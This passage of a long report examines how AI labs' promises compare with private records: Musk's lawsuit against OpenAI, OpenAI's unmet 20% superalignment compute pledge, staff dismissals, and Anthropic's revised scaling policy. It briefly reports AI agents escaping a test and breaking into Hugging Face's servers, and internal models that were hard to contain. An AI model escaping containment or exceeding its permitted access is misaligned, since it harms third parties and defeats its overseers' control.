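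Musk wanted control, and in messages that month Zilis and Brockman understood him to be set on 50 to 60% of the shares. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., which OpenAI (2024) presents as his proposed new structure for the lab. In the post's summary, OpenAI reports that Musk wanted to "unequivocally have initial control of the company". His sentence continued, "but this will change quickly", and he described a board of about 16 on which he would have a quarter of the influence. OpenAI printed the full email lower on the page, but many readers will have seen only the summary.

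In the email of 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they did not believe he would give up control. He answered nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said they could either do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and that he would stop funding them until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman replied the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

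### How each side quoted the September notes

Musk's lawyers and OpenAI have both published parts of the notes from a call that September. According to OpenAI's January 2026 post, a court filing by Musk said he insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In the longer notes, Musk asks how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is also a B-corp or an ordinary company. The filing presented his description of the new for-profit as a condition that OpenAI stay as it was.

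The longer notes only partly support OpenAI's case. Musk added that he would not shut down the nonprofit and that it should survive "in some form". He also said they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". So he wanted a for-profit with a charitable purpose and some surviving charity, and he was thinking about how the change would look. OpenAI argues that it has this structure today, with a nonprofit controlling a public benefit corporation. The two structures are broadly similar, but "in some form" leaves open how much money and power the nonprofit would have kept.

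Apparently relying on the shortened version of the same notes, Judge Gonzalez Rogers wrote in the January order that Musk insisted throughout the 2017 discussions that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". A reader who chose the order as the most neutral source available would have read one side's excerpt without knowing it.

### Reading the "lie" entry

Brockman's entry of 6 November 2017 became the best-known document in the case. Musk's filing quoted Brockman as writing that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", that he did not want to say it, and that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

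On its own, the excerpt supports two readings about equally well: that Brockman had told a lie, or that he was trying not to. Musk's lawyers introduced the lines by saying that Brockman "privately fretted about concealing their plans". They added his admission that Musk's story would "correctly" be that they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit. The excerpt looks like the writing of a man who has a secret plan and knows that his assurances are false, but Brockman writes that they cannot say a certain thing, and he uses the word "lie" only conditionally.

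The context strengthens the second reading. The next line in the notes OpenAI published begins "statement must be", followed by a draft of what to tell Musk, which was that they had concerns at the moment and wanted to see how much money they could raise. Brockman was choosing words for a meeting, and he rejected a promise because he might not keep it. By OpenAI's account, the commitment Musk demanded and never got included two more board seats for himself and an agreement not to leave for some time. OpenAI also quotes a ranking from the same entry, which put a for-profit with suitable controls first, a well-funded nonprofit second and quitting third, but was not yet a plan.

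But the context also creates new problems for Brockman, who writes a few lines later that "the true answer is that we want him out". Musk's filing ended its quotation at "still wanting to do the for profit", but the notes continue "just without him". The added words help OpenAI because Musk already knew that his colleagues liked the idea of a for-profit, having negotiated one with them for weeks, but they also hurt it because Musk had not been told that his colleagues might want to go ahead without him. OpenAI says in its post that "no one ever lied to Elon" and that the preference for a for-profit "was not a secret", which answers the charge of lying better than it answers Brockman's own worry about honesty.

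It is also unclear who "we" refers to. The same notes record Altman saying he would prefer to keep Musk involved, and Sutskever feeling it would be morally wrong to kick him out. Brockman wrote after the meeting that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Musk's lawyers quoted that line as a sign of guilt, but Brockman could equally have been talking himself out of the idea.

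The entry reads differently again when compared with what Musk was told. The table shows both records, drawn from the January order and the released emails.

| Date | What Musk heard | What others were writing or planning |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Altman is "enthusiastic" about the nonprofit. Zilis reports that Brockman and Sutskever would like to continue with it | Brockman calls this the only chance "to get out from Elon" |
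| 6 November 2017 | Brockman and Sutskever want more results in the nonprofit and will raise money there | "we truly want the b-corp" |
| Later in November 2017 | | Brockman, under the heading "our plan": "maybe we should flip to a for profit" |
| January 2018 | Brockman says they must "try our best to remain a non-profit". Altman is working on a new fundraising structure | |
| March 2018, after Musk left the board | Zilis reports that large companies may invest, with returns capped at 50 times | Altman shares plans for a commercial venture with Microsoft |
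| August 2018 | Altman sends Musk draft terms for OpenAI LP, the for-profit arm | |
| March 2019 | Altman sends a draft announcement, in which investors "should never expect a profit" | OpenAI sets the cap on profits above $250 billion |

What Brockman told Musk on 6 November closely matches the statement he had drafted. It was true, since they did go and raise money for the nonprofit, but it left out what Brockman most wanted. Three months later, OpenAI had no b-corp. It announced its for-profit arm 16 months after the entry, and Musk had seen the outline by then. So this part of the record does not show the lie Brockman described, in which a promise of commitment is followed shortly by a conversion.

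The earlier assurances are harder to judge. If anybody deceived Musk about the structure itself, it was most likely in the September statements, made just after his colleagues had spent weeks negotiating over a for-profit. Altman wrote his own message, but Zilis relayed what Brockman and Sutskever said. She wrote that they would "like to continue" with the nonprofit and knew they would have to give a guarantee. The judge describes this as an email from Brockman to Zilis, but in the email archive it is from Zilis to Musk, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) also treats it as hers. Because the email is a second-hand report of what the two men wanted, it is weak evidence that they promised anything. No released private note records what Altman really thought that week.

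The documents are stronger evidence of concealment than of a false promise. Brockman kept from Musk how much he wanted a for-profit without him, and felt bad about it. The entry from later in November, which OpenAI's post does not mention, shows that he kept thinking about a conversion after the meeting had gone well. He also wrote in it that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

Musk says he gave money on the condition that OpenAI be open source and stay a nonprofit, and OpenAI denies that he attached any conditions. His own conduct makes the conditions look weaker, since he agreed to less openness in 2016, registered a for-profit in 2017 and wanted OpenAI to attach itself to Tesla in 2018. He can reply that he withdrew the for-profit proposal on 20 September 2017 and told the others to stay a nonprofit or leave. He can also point out that OpenAI told him little about how the new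 company worked. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told him about the size of the profit cap or about OpenAI's transfer of nearly all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit.

At least one well-informed outsider understood OpenAI's original promise much as Musk says he did. When Microsoft learned of Altman's plans in March 2018, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether the big donors knew about them. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

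### The order, the trial and the verdict

The court considered these documents several times, first when Musk asked it to block OpenAI's restructuring. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported. She found the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but called it "a toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, which would have legally bound OpenAI to use the money for a particular purpose.

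OpenAI then asked her to decide the remaining claims without a trial. It argued that there was no evidence of a false statement, that Musk had not relied on one, and that he had sued too late. It also said he had no right to sue, because his money had passed through charities that took legal ownership of it. On 15 January 2026 she ruled against OpenAI on all these points.

At this stage, a judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find for the side opposing the motion, and must view the evidence in the light most favourable to that side. The judge wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" that he intended to deceive, but she did not find that he had. Marc Toberoff, a lawyer for Musk, nonetheless told Bloomberg that the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" of knowingly false assurances. OpenAI called the lawsuit baseless and said it looked forward to showing this at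 trial.

The trial began in Oakland in late April and lasted three weeks. Brockman testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*, 2026). He described his diary entries as a stream of consciousness, not a straightforward log of what he did or felt (Ars Technica, *OpenAI president forced to read his personal diary entries to jury*, 2026). This is plausible, since the notes jump between other people's remarks and his own, but one would also expect a defendant to say it. Musk's lawyer asked him about the "$1B" line, and Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was now worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026).

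Musk's three days of testimony included twists that cast some doubt on his version of events, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Trial Against OpenAI Hits Some Rough Spots in First Week* (2026). After two weeks, the same outlet's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no smoking-gun document had emerged. The judge said the trial came down to "who the jurors are going to believe". Although there was dated, written evidence, the case still depended on what witnesses said about it nearly nine years later.

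On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury took under two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it at once and dismissed the claims. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that those claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Brockman's notes had mattered most to the fraud claim in January, but Goldman does not list fraud among the questions the jury had to decide.

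The jury therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had made a promise or broken one. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a commentary from the University of Western Australia, points out that a verdict about a time limit concerns "timing, not purpose". The verdict does imply something about disclosure, because the time limit runs from when the person suing knew or should have known what had happened. OpenAI had so spent much of its defence showing how much it told Musk, and how early. Musk answered that the changes were gradual and that he discovered their full extent only in 2023. The jury evidently thought he had known enough well before then. The public was not a party to the case, and the jury was not asked what the public had known.

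Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date the limitations period began is a question of fact, and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. No ruling on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

### Litigation as a source of evidence

Lawsuits reveal people's reasons in their own words, with dates, which published policies cannot do. Without the 2016 email, outsiders could only have guessed that OpenAI's openness was connected to recruitment. The dates show that the founders discussed limits on openness before the launch, so the later closure was not simply a change of mind. They also show that Musk proposed a for-profit before he objected to one.

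Lawyers choose what to quote, and in this case both sides cut sentences at convenient points. Musk's filing omitted "just without him", and OpenAI's summaries omitted the words about recruitment and about Musk's control changing quickly. The record is more reliable because the two sides wanted opposite things and had reason to look for each other's errors. Musk's lawyers found the embarrassing lines, OpenAI published the text around them, and the judge quoted a further entry that OpenAI had left out. Readers should trust an excerpt much less when only one side has the documents or when a case settles early.

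The record still has gaps. The passage OpenAI published from 6 November has an omission in the middle, and the public copy of its 2025 motion lacks several passages from its account of 2017. The notes are also all Brockman's. His co-founders apparently didn't write as much down, or not in a form that has become public, so the record makes him look like the one with secrets. Altman was more careful about what he put in writing. In December 2018 he offered to talk to Musk about fundraising and hardware but said he "would prefer not to put either of those in email".

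The evidence also took years to become public. Sutskever's email came out after eight years and Brockman's notes after slightly more. By then the researchers OpenAI had recruited with its openness had long since joined, and the company had grown from a few dozen staff to a valuation of $852 billion, according to OPB. The documents came out only because a wealthy co-founder fell out with the others and sued. Another lab could have reasoned the same way, and without a similar lawsuit outsiders might never have found out.

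## Insider accounts: what staff and reporters have disclosed

Insiders can reveal a gap much sooner than a lawsuit can. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. Ten months later *Fortune* published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which reported that the company had never delivered it. But Kahn's sources were anonymous, and readers could not check what they said.

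### The 20% promise

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to make superintelligent AI do what people intend. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute is processing power, which AI labs get mostly from expensive specialised chips.

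The sentence is ambiguous. "Secured to date" seems to fix the amount at a fifth of whatever compute OpenAI had in July 2023, perhaps including chips it had ordered but not yet received. If so, the promised amount would become a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company grew. If its compute doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be a tenth of the total after one year and a fortieth after three. This was easy to miss, and the South China Morning Post described the promise as a fifth of OpenAI's compute. "Over the next four years" is also ambiguous, since OpenAI could have meant a fifth every year or a single fifth spread over all four.

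OpenAI also used the announcement to recruit. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported that the company urged machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment to "make the switch", and quoted Leike's tweet that 20% of compute "is not a small amount". Kydland and Prescott would expect such a promise to be hard to keep, because researchers act on it before the company has to provide the compute.

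### What the sources told Fortune

Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure, and posted that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. The following week, Kahn published the accounts of half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

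They said OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and gave the team far less than the promised level. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but senior staff routinely refused the team's requests. They said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

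These details make the story more credible. OpenAI must have had records of its quarterly budgets, so it could easily have disproved a false account. Its silence is not an admission, though, and companies often have other reasons not to discuss how they divide their chips.

The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Altman, who soon returned. They said the team had lost Sutskever, its only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. If so, losing Sutskever can't fully explain the shortage, and OpenAI may never have arranged to keep its promise.

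Leike was more careful in public than the anonymous sources. In the posts Kahn quotes, he complains about compute but doesn't mention the 20% commitment. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* later described him as claiming that OpenAI broke it.

### One or two per cent

In April 2026, the New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the superalignment team or closely with it told the reporters that the team got between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips.

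Whether this was a breach depends on what OpenAI promised. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, and listed three possibilities. The table compares them with the New Yorker's figure of 1–2%. It adjusts for the different baselines, since the 1–2% was apparently a share of all the compute OpenAI had at the time, whereas the promise was a share of what it had in July 2023.

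| What OpenAI might have meant | Due in the first year, as a share of July 2023 compute | Would 1–2% of total compute have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year for four years | 20% | Only if total compute had grown 10 to 20 times |
| 5% a year for four years | 5% | Only if total compute had grown 2.5 to 5 times |
| 1–2% a year at first, with most of it in the fourth year | 1–2% | Yes |

Tenfold growth in ten months is very unlikely, so OpenAI fell far short if it meant 20% every year. It could have been on schedule if it planned to supply most of the compute in the fourth year. But nobody seems to have told the team about such a plan, and the plan would be strange for a problem that OpenAI wanted to solve within four years.

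In July 2024, five senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour the 20% promise (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the company would keep allocating 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). In OpenAI's defence, he added that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team, but he gave no figure for what OpenAI had provided so far. Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* shows that Altman posted much the same thing, beginning "as we said last july".

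This differed slightly from what OpenAI had said the previous July. It had promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, and had described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. The announcement partly supports Kwon, because OpenAI also wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute". But the promise is much easier to keep if all safety work counts towards the 20%. By presenting this as the original promise, OpenAI revised it without saying so. Altman also left out "secured to date". Taken literally, that omission makes the promise bigger, so he may just have been writing loosely.

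The four years end in July 2027, so it is too early to say OpenAI has broken the company-wide version. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon answered the New Yorker article by calling the current alignment team "one of the largest and most compute rich research programs at OpenAI". This is also an insider account, and roon gave no number either.

Only one reported remark directly concerns what executives thought of the promise. According to the New Yorker, when Leike complained to Murati about the shortage, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she said this, at least one senior executive no longer believed in a promise that OpenAI had not withdrawn, but the remark doesn't show that she or Altman disbelieved it in July 2023. The team very probably got much less than its leaders had been led to expect, but it is still unknown whether OpenAI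 was insincere when it made the promise.

### The New Yorker's documents

Farrow and Marantz spoke to more than a hundred people, and to Altman more than a dozen times, they said on the WNYC Studios radio programme *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*. They also drew on internal documents. Sutskever had compiled about seventy pages of Slack messages in 2023 to persuade the board that Altman and Brockman should not be running OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI and is now Anthropic's chief executive, had written more than 200 pages of notes. Tech Brew reports that one of Sutskever's memos opens with a list of Altman's patterns of behaviour, starting with "Lying".

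The reporters described "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", many of them small, and found no single piece of conclusive evidence in either collection. The claims rest on quite different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, then a board member, voted against the for-profit structure, but the minutes recorded an abstention | Notes from the time | OpenAI supplied the minutes and said several employees recall him abstaining |
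| Executives seriously considered playing countries off against one another to raise money | Documents from the time and several participants | Brockman says he was not serious; OpenAI says it was one idea among many |
| Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela of plotting a coup, then denied saying so | Amodei's notes and a person briefed on the exchange | Altman says he accused them only of "political behavior" |
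| Altman told the directors who had fired him, "I can't change my personality" | Recollections of people on the call | Altman does not recall it |
| Some new directors never got an oral briefing on the inquiry into his firing | One person with direct knowledge | Altman says he believed they all had |
| OpenAI kept its better chips for profitable work | The belief of superalignment researchers | OpenAI disputes it |

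The written records in Karnofsky's case contradict each other, so they do not settle the dispute. The allegation is that the official minutes, normally more reliable than someone's notes, were wrong. According to the notes, the change came after a lawyer for the board warned that a dissenting vote might prompt further investigation of the new structure.

Amodei's notes are good evidence of what he believed and when, including during a quarrel with Altman over whether Microsoft could block a merger with a safer rival. They are weaker evidence of what Altman said or meant. The Slack messages contain other people's own words, but Sutskever selected them to make a case. In the Musk lawsuit, OpenAI could publish the lines around a damaging quotation, but New Yorker readers mostly have to trust the reporters' choice of excerpts from material that was already selective.

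### Sources who became rivals

Many of the best-placed critics now compete with OpenAI. Amodei runs Anthropic, and Leike went to work there, as Fortune (2025) noted. Sutskever and Murati each founded an AI company. Karnofsky, now also at Anthropic, is Amodei's brother-in-law. All of them could benefit if customers, recruits or regulators trusted OpenAI less.

The dates weaken this suspicion somewhat. Amodei took his notes while he worked at OpenAI, and Sutskever compiled his messages before he had a company of his own. According to the New Yorker, the two were never close, yet they reached similar conclusions about Altman. It is also natural for people who lose faith in one lab to start or join another, so rivalry can result from their criticism as well as motivate it.

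Some of what rivals say is unsupported, however. Altman's opponents, including intermediaries paid by Musk, were spreading damaging rumours about his personal life. Farrow and Marantz spent months investigating these rumours and found no evidence for them. Farrow said they made the better-supported criticism harder to see.

Altman called the New Yorker article "incendiary" in a blog post after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. A month later, a former board member and several former OpenAI officials testified at the Musk trial about a "toxic culture of lying". Altman denied under cross-examination that he had fostered one and said he believed he was "honest and trustworthy", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

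Altman has also argued that he adapted as circumstances changed. Marantz is sceptical, because Altman once recruited people by telling them that AI might kill everyone and now describes the alignment problem as closer to an annoyance. Farrow doesn't regard Altman as a villain and thinks he often believes what he is saying when he says it. If Farrow is right, Altman's promises could be sincere and still be a poor guide to what he will do.

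### The cost of speaking

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity (company shares they had already earned) or both. Until 2024 OpenAI made departing staff sign an agreement not to criticise it, and told them they would forfeit their vested equity if they refused. OpenAI could also take back the equity of anyone who signed and then broke the agreement or acknowledged that the clause existed.

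When the news site Vox revealed these terms in May 2024, Altman said he had not known about the equity provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He added that OpenAI had never used it. Even unused, the provision could keep people quiet if they expected to lose their shares for speaking out.

OpenAI removed the clauses that month, according to Altman. Kwon then told the senators that the company would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual, meaning OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. The senators had also asked whether OpenAI could punish critics by barring them from tender offers, the organised sales where a private company's staff can sell their shares. Kwon answered that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, which doesn't address the question.

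The old terms kept some critics silent, so early accounts probably understate how unhappy staff were. They also pushed other critics into anonymity, which made their claims harder to check. Former staff now speak more openly. Leike told the New Yorker, under his own name, that the superalignment effort had been "a pretty effective retention tool". Piedmont Exedra reported that Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified at the Musk trial. As a named witness under oath, she risked more by exaggerating than an anonymous source would.

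Kwon told the senators that OpenAI's staff had ways to raise safety concerns, and California's SB 53 now protects some lab employees who report severe risks. But a complaint that stays inside the company gives outsiders no evidence, however well the company handles it.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had parted ways with three employees who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). They were safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, gives both sides.

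Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The three wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

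OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say what information the three had mishandled.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a real rule while doing what they thought their safety work required. A lab also could hardly promise to protect its model weights if it couldn't dismiss people who mishandle secrets. Judging the case would require knowing what the researchers shared, what the rules allowed and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by staff in other jobs. METR presumably knows what it received from Korbak, but it may not know the rest.

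The researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the firings had discouraged open disagreement over safety. That could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings. Staff no longer risk their vested equity when they criticise the company, but they have now seen colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over contact with an outside evaluator.

### Private doubts at OpenAI and Anthropic

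In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios in November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

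Neither company's reply contradicted this. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Private doubts like these do not break any promise. Safety frameworks are supposed to turn them into decisions not to release a model. Either company's public commitments would diverge from its private reasoning if it released one of these models while the people who had tested it still thought it unsafe, or if it told the public that it had the models under control. The Axios report is useful mainly because it has a date, so outsiders can compare it with what the companies release and say next. It is less useful for measuring opinion, since two dozen sources are a small fraction of the staff of two large companies.

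### Who talks to reporters

People who thought the superalignment team got a fair share of compute had little reason to contact a journalist in 2024. Those who did talk were more likely to be angry or to have left. More sources may not correct this bias. Because the team was small, the four people who spoke to the New Yorker may include some of the six who spoke to Fortune, so the later figure may not independently confirm the earlier story.

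The accounts are also mostly about OpenAI. It may have broken more promises than its rivals, but it has also had a failed boardroom coup, a lawsuit from a co-founder and a stream of departures to a competitor, all of which can lead to disclosures. The lack of similar accounts about other labs is therefore weak evidence that those labs behave better.

Insiders usually know more about what happened than about why. The superalignment researchers knew firsthand that OpenAI had refused their requests, but they inferred that it was saving the good chips for profitable work. Someone who sat in the budget meetings might explain the refusals differently. OpenAI could settle much of the argument about the 20% by publishing how much computing power it gave to superintelligence alignment in each quarter since July 2023.

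## Promises revised in public: Anthropic's pause pledge and Meta's open models

Anthropic publicly gave up its best-known promise and published its reasons. People still disagree about whether it broke its word. The answer depends largely on the wording of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

### How the exception grew

Under the first version, Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, with only a narrow exception, which GovAI quotes in a footnote. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards would not have met that condition.

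Version 2.0, in October 2024, made the exception much wider. The company could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" protections. In that case, Anthropic would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The industry normally includes less careful developers, so the pause commitment now depended on what other companies did.

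Anthropic did not draw attention to this. The changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eleven changes for version 2.0, but not the wider exception. Anthropic wrote there that it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Its web page of RSP updates doesn't mention the exception either. Judging by these two accounts, Anthropic made the change silently, although anyone who read the new policy's footnotes could have found it.

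The history also complicates Karnofsky's defence that Anthropic's policy always had an escape clause in case rivals were less careful. That is a fair description of version 2.0 but a generous one of version 1.0, which contained something much narrower. His defence better fits the general idea of such policies, which he developed with METR. METR's 2023 introduction to them suggested that a company might keep going if its rivals did, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that it was no longer safe to do so.

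| Version | Date | Main changes to safeguards and pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause if safeguards are not ready, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider exception for less careful rivals; full testing every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New thresholds; no more commitment to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
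| 3.0 | February 2026 | No pause commitment; new Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Explicit statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | More say over outside review for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | New definition of the threshold for automated AI research; full Risk Reports for at least 200 staff, no longer for everyone with regular clearance |

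Anthropic logged most of the smaller changes and sometimes admitted faults. When it moved to testing every six months, it disclosed that its latest tests had been three days late and that some had not used basic techniques for getting a model's best performance.

Version 2.2 made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet as it fell due. Anthropic had previously said explicitly that this security did not have to stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In the same month that it activated ASL-3, it extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but the timing is awkward. Karnofsky says some people had thought the aim was to stop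 even technical staff with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available.

### What version 3.0 kept, moved and added

In the version of 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It kept its ASL-3 protections, and GovAI stresses that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards. Anthropic also kept rules on internal reporting, including a promise not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns.

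Anthropic turned its harder promises into recommendations. These included security good enough to prevent theft by most states and, before a company goes ahead with a very capable model, a strong argument that the model won't help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic said it would advocate these measures but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's revised policy added two kinds of document. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover released models and the riskier internal ones. In them, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and in some cases an outside reviewer must also assess the reports. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals on which Anthropic will publicly grade itself, though it says they are not hard commitments. By early April it had met two of them. One was to launch ambitious security research projects, and Anthropic replaced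 that goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

Anthropic kept some conditional pauses. An appendix to version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits it to delaying its most capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong safety case or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its serious competitors have good safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. But it has promised no delay in a close race against a careless competitor, which was the original worry. Karnofsky describes this part of the policy as mostly a way of signalling intentions, with small benefits and small drawbacks.

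Other changes got less explanation. GovAI points out that Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks without giving a reason. Anthropic also removed a threshold for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model had reached it, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own. On 10 February, two weeks before removing the threshold, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

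This looks suspicious, although Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on the same day, even though it wasn't sure the policy required one. It was evidently willing to do the analysis, but it gave up the obligation to show that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

In version 3.0, Anthropic blamed a collective action problem, in which nobody gains by holding back alone. It argued that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had "not yet arisen", so it was withdrawing from the promise before the promise had been tested.

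In its announcement, Anthropic added that the thresholds had turned out to be much less clear than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not show the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had given ambiguous results, and by the time such a trial finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but evidence this weak was unlikely to persuade them. It could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but said this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

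Karnofsky's main argument is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that its models were dangerous. The next thresholds were for models that could help well-resourced groups with weapons or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross these within two years. People generally understood the policy to require defences against state-backed attackers at that point, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build them in time without a slowdown that amounted to a pause. So if staff declared a threshold crossed, their company might have to stop for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked these abilities, though he doesn't think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls.

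This account is unusually candid, and it gives outsiders a reason to doubt Anthropic's earlier risk assessments. It also convincingly explains why such a rule would fail, but it supports more than one remedy. Anthropic removed the pressure by removing the consequence. It could instead have kept the consequence and let someone outside the company decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky regards outside review as promising but still experimental, and ordering a pause would have been a lot to ask of a reviewer.

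He also argued that Anthropic would do little good by pausing alone. Some companies close behind would see the pause as an opportunity, and since nobody could prove that the danger was real, Anthropic would seem to be raising a false alarm. The old policy had been useful where its goals were achievable. He credits it with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak for help with weapons, because that work required cooperation from many busy teams that might otherwise have had other priorities.

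Anthropic and Holden Karnofsky, the policy's lead drafter, gave slightly different reasons for the change. Anthropic put the collective action problem first, while Karnofsky writes that he doesn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, since some rivals would race whatever the others did. Anthropic also listed the political climate, but he says that the poor prospects for regulation were not new and that the change was mainly about fixing design flaws. The two accounts are compatible, and Karnofsky said he spoke only for himself, but someone who read only Anthropic's account would have missed the reason that mattered most to him.

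### What staff told outsiders

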